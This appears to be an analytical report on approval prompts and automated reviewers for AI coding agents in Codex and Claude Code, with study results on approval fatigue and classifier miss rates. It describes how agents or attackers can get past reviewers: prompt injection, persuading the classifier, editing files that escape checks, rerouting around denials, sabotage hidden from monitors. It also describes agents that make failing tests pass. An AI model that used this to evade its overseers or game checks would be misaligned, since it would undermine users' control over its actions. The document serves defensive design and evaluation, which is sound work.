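*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents harming users' files and traced 105 of them partly to the way users reviewed actions. In 80 reports, the user had let the agent act without prompts. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a prompt to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains.

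### Why more prompts protect less

People pay less attention to a warning they have seen many times. *Revisiting the Design Agenda for Privacy Notices and Security Warnings* (2023) describes a brain-imaging experiment in which activity in the visual processing centre fell as people repeatedly saw security warnings. Attention recovered after a break, and varying the warning's appearance also helped.

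In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Of those who answered the questions about permissions, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but said that after many similar requests, "I stopped caring".

A harness that asks for approval after every failure creates these conditions, because its user learns that most prompts follow a failing test or a typing error. When a hostile package fakes a sandbox error, the resulting prompt looks like all the others.

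Showing people fewer prompts doesn't necessarily restore their attention, though. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond the task, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass.

| Who decided | Prompts per person | Approval of excessive actions, when asked |
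|---|---|---|
| The user, every time | 18.0 | 40.3% |
| A model, which passed doubtful actions to the user | 10.0 | 46.1% |
| The user's own rules: "allow", "ask" or "never" | 10.9 | 66.8% |

People who saw fewer prompts approved more of the excessive actions. Eighteen prompts may be too few to tire anyone, so the experiment doesn't refute approval fatigue. The last group is also hard to compare with the others, because its members saw a prompt only where they had chosen "ask". They chose it for 114 of their 140 rules, and then usually said yes when prompted. Of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in this group, people had approved 133.

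Microsoft had a similar experience with Windows Vista, which asked the user before a program made changes to the system. Ben Fathi reported in *User Account Control* that the share of sessions with at least one prompt fell from 50% to 33% by the first major update, but the share of prompts that users approved rose from 89% to 91%. The prompts also led software makers to stop demanding administrator rights they didn't need, and the number of programs and tasks that triggered a prompt fell from 775,312 to 168,149. Vista's prompts may have reduced risk more by pressuring those companies than by informing users.

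Which prompts are removed also matters. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) simulated users who became more likely to approve with each prompt. When the system asked only about payment amounts and new payees, attacks succeeded in 31% of sessions, and 25 of those 31 percentage points came from actions it no longer asked about. The fatigue model was an assumption, so the exact figures mean little, but the simulation illustrates how a system with fewer prompts can stop asking about actions that still need approval.

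### How well the study holds up

Anthropic was testing its own product and published the result in the article that announced auto mode as the new default. It described the commands as clearly dangerous but did not list them. It also did not report how often the testers or the classifier refused harmless commands in the experiment, which matters because a reviewer that refused everything would have scored 100%.

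The testers may also have guessed, correctly, that nothing they approved in a test environment could hurt them, and they may have wanted to finish. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 30.8% said they were more careful at work than on personal projects, so some people adjust to the stakes. But the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful.

Anthropic has some evidence from real work, where users did have something to lose. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged in May and June 2026, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But a model graded the harm, and the gap may partly reflect different users or different work because users chose their own mode.

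A minority of users may be more careful than the average. Anthropic concedes that for someone who checks every action carefully, switching to the classifier is "arguably a regression". Such people are hard to identify. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, far more than the share of testers who refused. Wu and colleagues found that 61% of developers who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code often approved some type of action without a close look. Knowing the risks didn't seem to make developers more careful. Of those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved without close review, compared with 43% of the others.

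Independent experiments found fewer bad approvals than Anthropic's 86%. Yan's participants approved 40.3% of bad requests when asked about every request. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) measured 55.0% with an ordinary prompt. Both experiments were short, and a large share of the requests were bad (seven of 18 in one, half in the other), so participants had reason to stay alert. A developer's day, with one dangerous request among dozens of routine ones, is more like Anthropic's experiment. The 13.6% figure may well be wrong for any particular team, but all three experiments found that people approve many requests they should refuse.

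None of them tested a prompt that follows a real failure. An error might make users more alert, because something has visibly gone wrong. It might also make them less careful, because the agent now has a plausible reason to ask for more access and they want the task finished. I expect the second effect to be larger for a retry outside the sandbox, because the command often looks harmless and the danger comes from removing the sandbox's limits. Researchers could test this by showing the same request to two groups, only one of which had just seen the command fail.

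### What a request should tell the user

Most approval prompts in current products show a raw command on one line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). Redesigning prompts can help users understand why they appear. In Microsoft's laboratory tests, 13% of participants could give specific details about why a Windows Vista prompt had appeared, compared with 83% for redesigned prompts.

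Hossain and colleagues tested whether more information also changes decisions. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into `report.csv`, and it then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so the request looks fine to anyone who doesn't know what the file contains. Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, with one of four kinds of prompt.

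| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Those details, the user's original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts in any form. The further improvement from showing a plain statement of the consequence instead of the log could be due to chance.

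The relevant facts are fairly easy to list when an agent requests more access after a failure. In this example, the agent needs to download a Rust program's dependencies.

| What the user needs to know | Example | Who should supply it |
|---|---|---|
| The restriction | The sandbox has no network access | Harness |
| The evidence | The lookup of `index.crates.io` failed, and the settings show that the network is off | Agent, with the error text attached by the harness |
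| The access wanted | Connections to the package index and its download server, with no extra file access | Harness |
| The duration | One run of `cargo fetch` | Harness |
| The alternative | The disk holds no copy of the packages; without them, the agent can write the program but not compile it | Agent |

The harness should fill in the access and duration because it will enforce them. Hossain and colleagues likewise recommend taking the action from a trusted record, not from the agent's own description. The Codex sample request described creating a file but was for network access, and using a trusted record would have exposed the mismatch. Salerno and colleagues would also include whether and how the user can undo the action.

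The user's answer can be unclear too. Salerno and colleagues interviewed someone who refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and carried on by another route. The interviewee couldn't tell whether that route respected the refusals. A prompt could therefore let users reject either the single command or the whole approach. Salerno and colleagues also warn against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, since the user may only have been tired or in a hurry.

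Informative requests take longer to read. At 33 seconds each, the 720 requests in OpenAI's snapshot would occupy someone for more than six and a half hours, so this much detail is practical only if the harness asks rarely. If an agent can foresee that it will need the package index, it could include that access in its plan. Users are much more likely to question a plan than a prompt in the middle of the work.

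## Automated reviewers in Codex and Claude Code

People approve most of what agents ask for, including much that they should refuse, so OpenAI and Anthropic both let users have a second model make these decisions. Anthropic described auto mode for Claude Code in March 2026, and OpenAI released Auto-review for Codex a month later. The second model only decides whether an action should run and has no task of its own to finish. Trębacz and colleagues say this makes it easier to test and improve.

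### Which actions reach the reviewer

Auto-review takes over only where Codex would have asked the user. The agent keeps the same sandbox and limits. OpenAI's *Auto-review* calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". When the agent asks to run a command outside the sandbox, edit a file outside the permitted folders or connect to a blocked host, the harness sends the request to the reviewer. It also sends some MCP tool calls and visits to new websites. In Trębacz and colleagues' snapshot, 9,280 of the 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox and never went to the reviewer.

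Claude Code's sandbox is off by default, so auto mode can't rely on it to pick out the risky actions. It sorts them by type instead, in an order that Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* sets out:

1. The user's own rules come first. They can allow an action, forbid it or require a prompt.
2. Claude Code approves most reads, and edits to files in the project folder, apart from a few protected files.
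3. Everything else goes to the reviewing model, called the classifier. This includes most shell commands, web requests and retries outside the sandbox.

Both designs can miss harm that depends on the contents of a project's files. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks the agent to remove old build files and recompile, so the agent runs `make clean && make`. The project's Makefile determines what this deletes. In one project it deletes only the `build` folder, and in another it deletes the source code and the Git history.

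Codex would run the command in its sandbox without review, and the sandbox would protect the Git history but not the source code. If the agent responded to the blocked deletion by asking to rerun the command outside the sandbox, the reviewer would check it then, perhaps after the source code was gone. Claude Code's classifier would check the command before it ran, but the command is the same in both projects.

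A user's rules can also let actions bypass the reviewer. Auto mode suspends the broadest rules, such as one that allows any Python program, until the user leaves the mode. Narrow rules, such as one that allows `npm test`, still apply, which leaves much the same gap as Codex's lasting rule for `pytest`. Users who find this too risky can have the classifier check every shell command, which is slower.

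### What each reviewer reads

| | Codex's reviewer | Claude Code's classifier |
|---|---|---|
| The user's messages | Yes | Yes |
| The agent's messages to the user | Yes | No |
| The agent's hidden reasoning | No | No |
| The agent's tool calls | The relevant ones | Yes, except read-only lookups |
| The output of those calls | The relevant parts | No |
| Further evidence | It can read files, but rarely does | A few facts from the harness |

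Anthropic leaves the agent's messages out of the classifier's input so that the classifier judges what the agent did, regardless of what the agent wrote about it. Otherwise, the agent might persuade the classifier to allow an action by claiming, for instance, that the user had implicitly approved it earlier.

The classifier doesn't receive tool output, which can contain a stranger's instructions, for example from a web page (an attack called prompt injection). It can often judge an action without that output. If a file tells the agent to send the project's passwords to a web address and the agent tries to, the classifier can still detect that the user didn't ask for this. A separate scanner checks tool output before the agent reads it and adds a warning to anything suspicious.

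Anthropic also tested other versions of the classifier. Adding the agent's messages and the tool output made it worse at catching overeager actions. The version given only the tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things users had plainly asked for.

The drawback is that the classifier can't tell where the agent got its information. If the agent cancels job `abc123` and the user never mentioned that ID, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked it up or made it up. Anthropic accepts this limitation, and some of its later rules work around it. For example, the classifier now blocks a forced deletion of a folder if the command names the folder only through a variable whose value came from earlier output. The agent can try again with the full path written out.

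Withholding tool output from the classifier matters more when the agent retries after an error, because the error message is itself tool output. When the agent asks to rerun a build script outside the sandbox, the classifier receives the command but not the "Operation not permitted" error that prompted the request. It can judge whether the command looks dangerous and whether the user authorised it, but it can't check the agent's diagnosis. In terms of the earlier condition for escalation, *pV* > *L*, it estimates *L* but accepts *p* without checking it.

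Codex's reviewer can read the error. In a March 2026 code change, OpenAI also made the harness give the reviewer the real reason for a retry, such as a sandbox or network denial, without presenting the agent's own justification as that reason. A reviewer with this evidence could notice that a missing comma had caused the failure. But OpenAI designed the reviewer to block harm, such as leaked secrets and irreversible deletions, so it will probably approve a needless request that looks harmless. Reading output also exposes the reviewer to text from attackers, including fake sandbox errors.

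In Anthropic's design, a main agent can hand part of a task to a helper agent, but the instructions then appear in the helper's conversation as if a user had written them. The classifier therefore checks the task before the helper starts, when it can still detect that the user didn't write it. It also checks the helper's actions as they happen and again at the end, when it can only attach a warning to the results.

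### What the companies measured

In OpenAI's snapshot, the reviewer denied 7 of the 720 requests. The agent found a safer way to continue in 4 of those cases and stopped to ask the user in the other 3, so the user was interrupted 3 times instead of 720. OpenAI calls the snapshot illustrative because the numbers depend on the work and the user's sandbox setup.

Trębacz and colleagues also ran the reviewer on real requests that users had approved, and it approved 99.1% of them. They treat this rate as a measure of convenience. It is weak evidence of safety, because users approve dangerous requests too, and the reviewer may have been right not to approve some of the other 0.9%.

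Dangerous requests were too rare in OpenAI's real traffic to test the reviewer on, so the researchers used synthetic ones. The reviewer caught 90.3% of overeager actions, which included unintended data transfers, weakened security settings and irreversible operations. It caught 99.3% of prompt injections that tried to run an attacker's code, steal secrets or upload data. That figure fell to 90.2% when destructive deletions and data tampering were included. OpenAI says the reviewer mostly let these cases through because they weren't serious enough to block, and that its researchers often agreed.

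Anthropic's classifier works in two stages. The first gives a yes-or-no answer without reasoning and is instructed to block when in doubt. The second reviews only what the first flagged, and reasons before it answers.

| | Harmless actions blocked, in 10,000 real tool calls | Missed, of 52 real overeager actions | Missed, of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
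| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage can only turn a block into an approval, so it removes false alarms but also lets more dangerous actions through. Anthropic accepted this tradeoff because a classifier that blocked one harmless action in twelve would be hard to work with. Even a low false-alarm rate adds up over a long session. At Gusto, an Anthropic customer, about 10% of sessions between mid-May and August included at least one denial, though some of those denials were presumably correct.

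The 17% is about nine of the 52 actions. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The sample also leaves out any overeager action that nobody noticed, because Anthropic collected the 52 from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but interpreted the user's consent too broadly. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" doesn't authorise a force-push, which overwrites the branch's history on the server. In other cases, the classifier treated the user's approval of one action as permission for the next similar one. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions, but every change did more harm than good.

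OpenAI's 90.3% and Anthropic's implied 83% both suggest that a reviewer's approval is stronger evidence that a request is safe than a typical user's approval. They don't show which reviewer is better, because one figure comes from synthetic cases and the other from real ones. In the earlier invented case, 1 request in 100 is dangerous. Approval by the testers in Anthropic's study would lower that chance only to 0.89%, while a reviewer's approval would lower it to about 0.1% with OpenAI's figures and 0.17% with Anthropic's. These estimates hold only if real requests resemble the ones in the companies' tests.

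Anthropic also paid a company called Trajectory Labs to compare the two products directly. Trajectory Labs ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each on the July 2026 versions of both products, and Anthropic published the results.

| | With the reviewer | With no reviewer and full access |
|---|---|---|
| Claude models in Claude Code | 0% of attacks succeeded | 0.09% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 5.83% | 19.03% |

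These results reflect the models more than the reviewers. The first column seems to favour Anthropic's reviewer, but the second shows that the Claude models resisted almost every attack by themselves, which left auto mode very few to stop. Auto-review and the sandbox together stopped about 70% of the attacks that would have succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had also released a new version of Auto-review about a week before Anthropic published. Willison wrote that he would love to believe the Claude result but wanted more independent confirmation.

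### Independent tests of auto mode

The first independent evaluation of auto mode gave much worse results. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a user's aim is clear but the request doesn't specify its limits. They wrote 128 such prompts for server-management tasks and examined the agent's 253 actions that changed something.

Auto mode missed 81.0% of the actions it should have blocked, partly because 36.8% of the 253 actions were edits to files in the project, which the classifier doesn't check. Even among the 160 actions it did check, the classifier missed 70.3% of those it should have blocked and blocked 31.9% of those it should have allowed.

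The classifier approved about 70% of the unauthorised actions and about 68% of the authorised ones, so on these tasks its approval was almost no evidence that the user had authorised the action.

Ji and colleagues criticise auto mode for assuming that dangerous actions pass through the shell. It performed worst in tasks that involved cleaning up old files and records, where it missed 92.9% of dangerous actions. When the command-line program that the agent expected to use was unavailable, the agent often edited the underlying state files directly. An ordinary failure thus led to edits that the classifier doesn't check. Anthropic skips these edits because the user can review them later through version control. That works for source code, but less well for a file that controls a running system, because restoring the file may not undo what the system has already done.

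Ji and colleagues deliberately chose ambiguous requests, so the 81.0% doesn't estimate how often auto mode fails in ordinary use. They say their result reflects a different workload from Anthropic's and doesn't contradict the 17%. Anthropic has also replaced the classifier's model and added many rules since April. Still, the weakness Ji and colleagues found is close to the one Anthropic found in its own data, since both concern how far a user's consent extends. That question comes up often after an error, because the user agreed to the original plan and has said nothing about the workaround.

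Wu and colleagues tested auto mode later in the year. Of 682 tasks in which a reasonable-looking request could lead to harm, 14.8% ended in harm with auto mode and 19.7% with no approval. In another 102 tasks, the researchers hid the harm inside a script or program that the user had asked the agent to run, and the rates rose to 62.7% with auto mode and 71.6% with no approval. The researchers used GPT-5.6 Luna as the classifier and GLM-5.3-Flash as the agent, rather than Anthropic's models, so the results are better evidence about the design than about Anthropic's product. The runs without approval also used a different harness.

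The researchers' explanation is that a reviewer can't judge a command from its text if the harm lies in the code that the command runs. Their system, CAPER, first runs the command in a container with no network access and records what the command does. A reviewing model then reads a short report of the effects. If the model rejects the command, CAPER restores the container to its earlier state.

In one test, a user asked for a database migration with `make migrate`, which also deleted three tables. Auto mode allowed the command. CAPER's report showed the database shrinking from 32 KB to 20 KB, and the reviewer refused the command. The agent then made a backup and ran only the migration script, which left the tables intact.

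With CAPER, harm fell to 6.7% on the first set of tasks and 7.8% on the second. It blocked 1.0% of otherwise identical tasks in which the program was harmless. A reviewer that only predicted a command's effects prevented about as much harm but blocked 61.8% of the harmless versions.

A trial run of this kind would help because the only conclusive way to test whether confinement caused a failure is to run the command with more access. But CAPER can only undo changes inside its container. It can't undo an email or a payment, so it has to cut off the network, and a command that needs the network will fail in the trial. A hostile program could also detect the trial and do nothing harmful until it was over.

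Wu and colleagues left Codex out of the comparison. Most of the harm in their tasks happens inside the project folder, where Codex's reviewer wouldn't see it.

### After a denial

A sandbox blocks both harmless and harmful commands, so after a sandbox error the agent may reasonably look for another way to get the same result, or ask for more access. Either response would usually be wrong after a reviewer denial, because the reviewer blocked the action because of what it would do.

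Codex therefore gives the agent the reviewer's reason for a denial instead of returning an ordinary error. It also tells the agent not to pursue the same outcome by a workaround or indirect route, to continue only with a "materially safer alternative", and otherwise to stop and ask the user. Claude Code similarly tells the agent to look for a safer path and not to work around the block.

Suppose an agent needs a code formatter, and a website recommends downloading an installation script and running it immediately. The reviewer denies this because the script could do anything. Saving the script to a file and then running it would circumvent the denial, since the same unknown code would run. If the project's dependency list already includes the formatter, the agent can install that version from the usual package archive, which is safer because somebody chose it. If the formatter isn't listed,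 the agent should ask the user.

OpenAI reports that its agents find an acceptable solution after more than half of denials. It also watches for agents that try to game the reviewer, but it hasn't published how often that happens.

An agent can find a safer path more easily if it knows why its action was blocked. Claude Code used to give a reason, but according to Anthropic's *Configure auto mode*, in most sessions the agent now receives only the fixed text "Blocked by classifier", because the classifier scores each action for severity and writes no explanation. This change probably leads to more wasted effort, since agents in the experiments on blocked tool calls described earlier wasted less when a denial came with an explanation. Without a reason, an agent can't easily tell whether its next attempt is a safer alternative or the same action in another form.

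The user can overrule most denials. In Codex, the `/approve` command lists recently denied actions and lets the user approve one for a single retry. The reviewer still checks the retry. It takes the user's approval into account but can refuse again if its policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial.

In Claude Code, the user can mark a denied action for retry, or authorise it in the next message. The message has to be specific, so "force-push this branch" authorises a force-push but "clean up the repo" doesn't. Some denials can't be overridden in either way. Anthropic designed the classifier never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, so a user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

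### When the reviewer keeps refusing, or doesn't answer

An agent that is repeatedly denied is probably misunderstanding something or pursuing a result the user wouldn't want. Codex and Claude Code both limit the number of denials.

| | Codex | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Denials in a row | 3 | 3 |
| Denials overall | 10 in the last 50 reviews of the same turn | 20 in a session |
| What happens then | The harness ends the agent's turn with a warning | Auto mode pauses and the user gets ordinary prompts |

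Any other result resets the count of consecutive denials. The second limit catches an agent whose denials alternate with approvals.

In OpenAI's snapshot, the reviewer denied about 1 request in 100. Ten denials in 50 reviews is twenty times that rate, which is a good sign that something is wrong. Claude Code's limit of 20 blocks is a total, so an agent doing only harmless work can eventually reach it. If the classifier mistakenly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, the agent would reach the limit after about 5,000 actions. The user then sees a prompt, approves the action, and auto mode resumes.

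Repeated denials can also mean that the reviewer lacks information. By default, Claude Code's classifier trusts only the project folder and the servers named in the project's Git settings, so it may block every upload to a company's own storage. Anthropic advises users to describe such places in the settings. Similarly, if too many routine requests reach Auto-review, OpenAI advises users to widen the sandbox by one folder or one narrow rule rather than teach the reviewer to approve them all. In both cases, a person who knows what the work requires makes a small, permanent change.

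The limits matter most in unattended runs, where Claude Code's limit has become weaker. In March, reaching either threshold ended the run. Now the action is still blocked, but the agent keeps working. One mistaken block no longer ends an overnight run, but an agent with no permitted way to finish can keep spending money, as the agents in Boundary-Bench did on their impossible tasks.

Sometimes the reviewer gives no answer, perhaps because its model is overloaded. Codex reports a timeout separately from a denial and tells the agent that a timeout alone doesn't prove the action unsafe. Claude Code also distinguishes a classifier error from a verdict. When a separate safety check refuses the classifier's own request, Claude Code blocks the action but doesn't count the block towards the stopping limits.

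A timeout isn't an approval either. Running the action anyway would violate the principle of fail-safe defaults, because an outage would then remove the protection. A timeout is an ordinary failure of the reviewer, and the agent can respond as it would to any busy server, by doing other work and asking again later. It has no reason to abandon the action or look for a way around the review.

### Changes since the first releases

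The companies change their reviewers often, and a small change can have a large effect. *The Guardian False-Positive Crisis* (2026), a post on a blog about Codex, reports that OpenAI revised the reviewer's instructions on 9 July 2026, and that the reviewer then began to treat ordinary uploads to developers' own private repositories as data theft. OpenAI restored the old instructions four days later, and the post quotes its release note as referring to "a prompting regression". The post is a weak source for the scale of the problem, but the rollback shows why error rates from April may not apply to the reviewer customers use today.

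OpenAI has kept adjusting what the reviewer reads. Releasebot's *Codex Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists a November change that reserves part of the reviewer's limited reading space for the results of selected commands.

Anthropic's classifier has moved a little in the same direction. It began on Sonnet 4.6 and now runs on Claude Sonnet 5 by default, and it also reads CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions for the project. The classifier still doesn't read raw tool output, but the harness now supplies some of the facts it was missing. Before a command that could discard unsaved work, the harness runs `git status` and shows the classifier whether there is any. The harness also checks whether the destination of an upload is public or private.

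Anthropic made some of these changes after two weeks of testing by Apollo Research, an AI safety company. Apollo kept one set of attacks secret so that Anthropic couldn't tune the classifier to them. On that set, the improved classifier caught about half of the attacks the earlier version had missed and missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. Across all the attacks, the share missed fell from 12% to 7%. Apollo built the attacks to find weaknesses, so the 7% isn't an estimate of the miss rate in everyday work.

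The list of actions the classifier blocks has also grown. Several of the newer rules cover shortcuts an agent might take after a failure. The failures in the first column are illustrations.

| What might fail | Shortcut that the classifier now blocks |
|---|---|
| The company's internal archive lacks a package | Installing it from a public archive instead |
| A download fails a security check | Running it again with an option such as `--insecure` |
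| A test of the login system | Deleting the test, or making it always pass |
| A cloud request, for lack of credentials | Using the credentials of the machine that the agent runs on |

None of these shortcuts necessarily involves leaving a sandbox, and the agent's account may well have permission to take all of them. A user can usually still authorise a specific shortcut by naming it.

### Limits that both companies admit

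Neither company presents its reviewer as a guarantee. Testers have misled both into approving actions the reviewers should have blocked. OpenAI is fixing the cases it knows about, but doesn't expect this kind of system ever to be as certain as a fixed rule.

Trębacz and colleagues add that Auto-review doesn't protect against a model that is hiding its aims. Such a model could write a request that looks harmless, or do its damage inside the sandbox, where Auto-review doesn't check actions. They recommend monitoring the agent's reasoning as well. Anthropic regards the two methods as complementary. Its classifier ignores reasoning, so it can still stop a harmful action when the model has concealed its motive, while a reasoning monitor might catch a bad motive behind an action that looks harmless.

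Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Users can do this without turning off auto mode by writing a rule that requires a prompt for certain commands, such as every `git push`. The classifier can't override such a rule. Codex has similar rules, which require fresh approval from a person.

A user can also tell Claude "don't push until I review". The classifier then blocks pushes until the user lifts the restriction, even if the agent decides the review has happened. But the classifier finds the instruction by rereading the conversation each time, so the restriction is lost if Claude Code drops that message when it shortens a long conversation to save space. Anthropic therefore advises users to write a rule for any limit that has to last.
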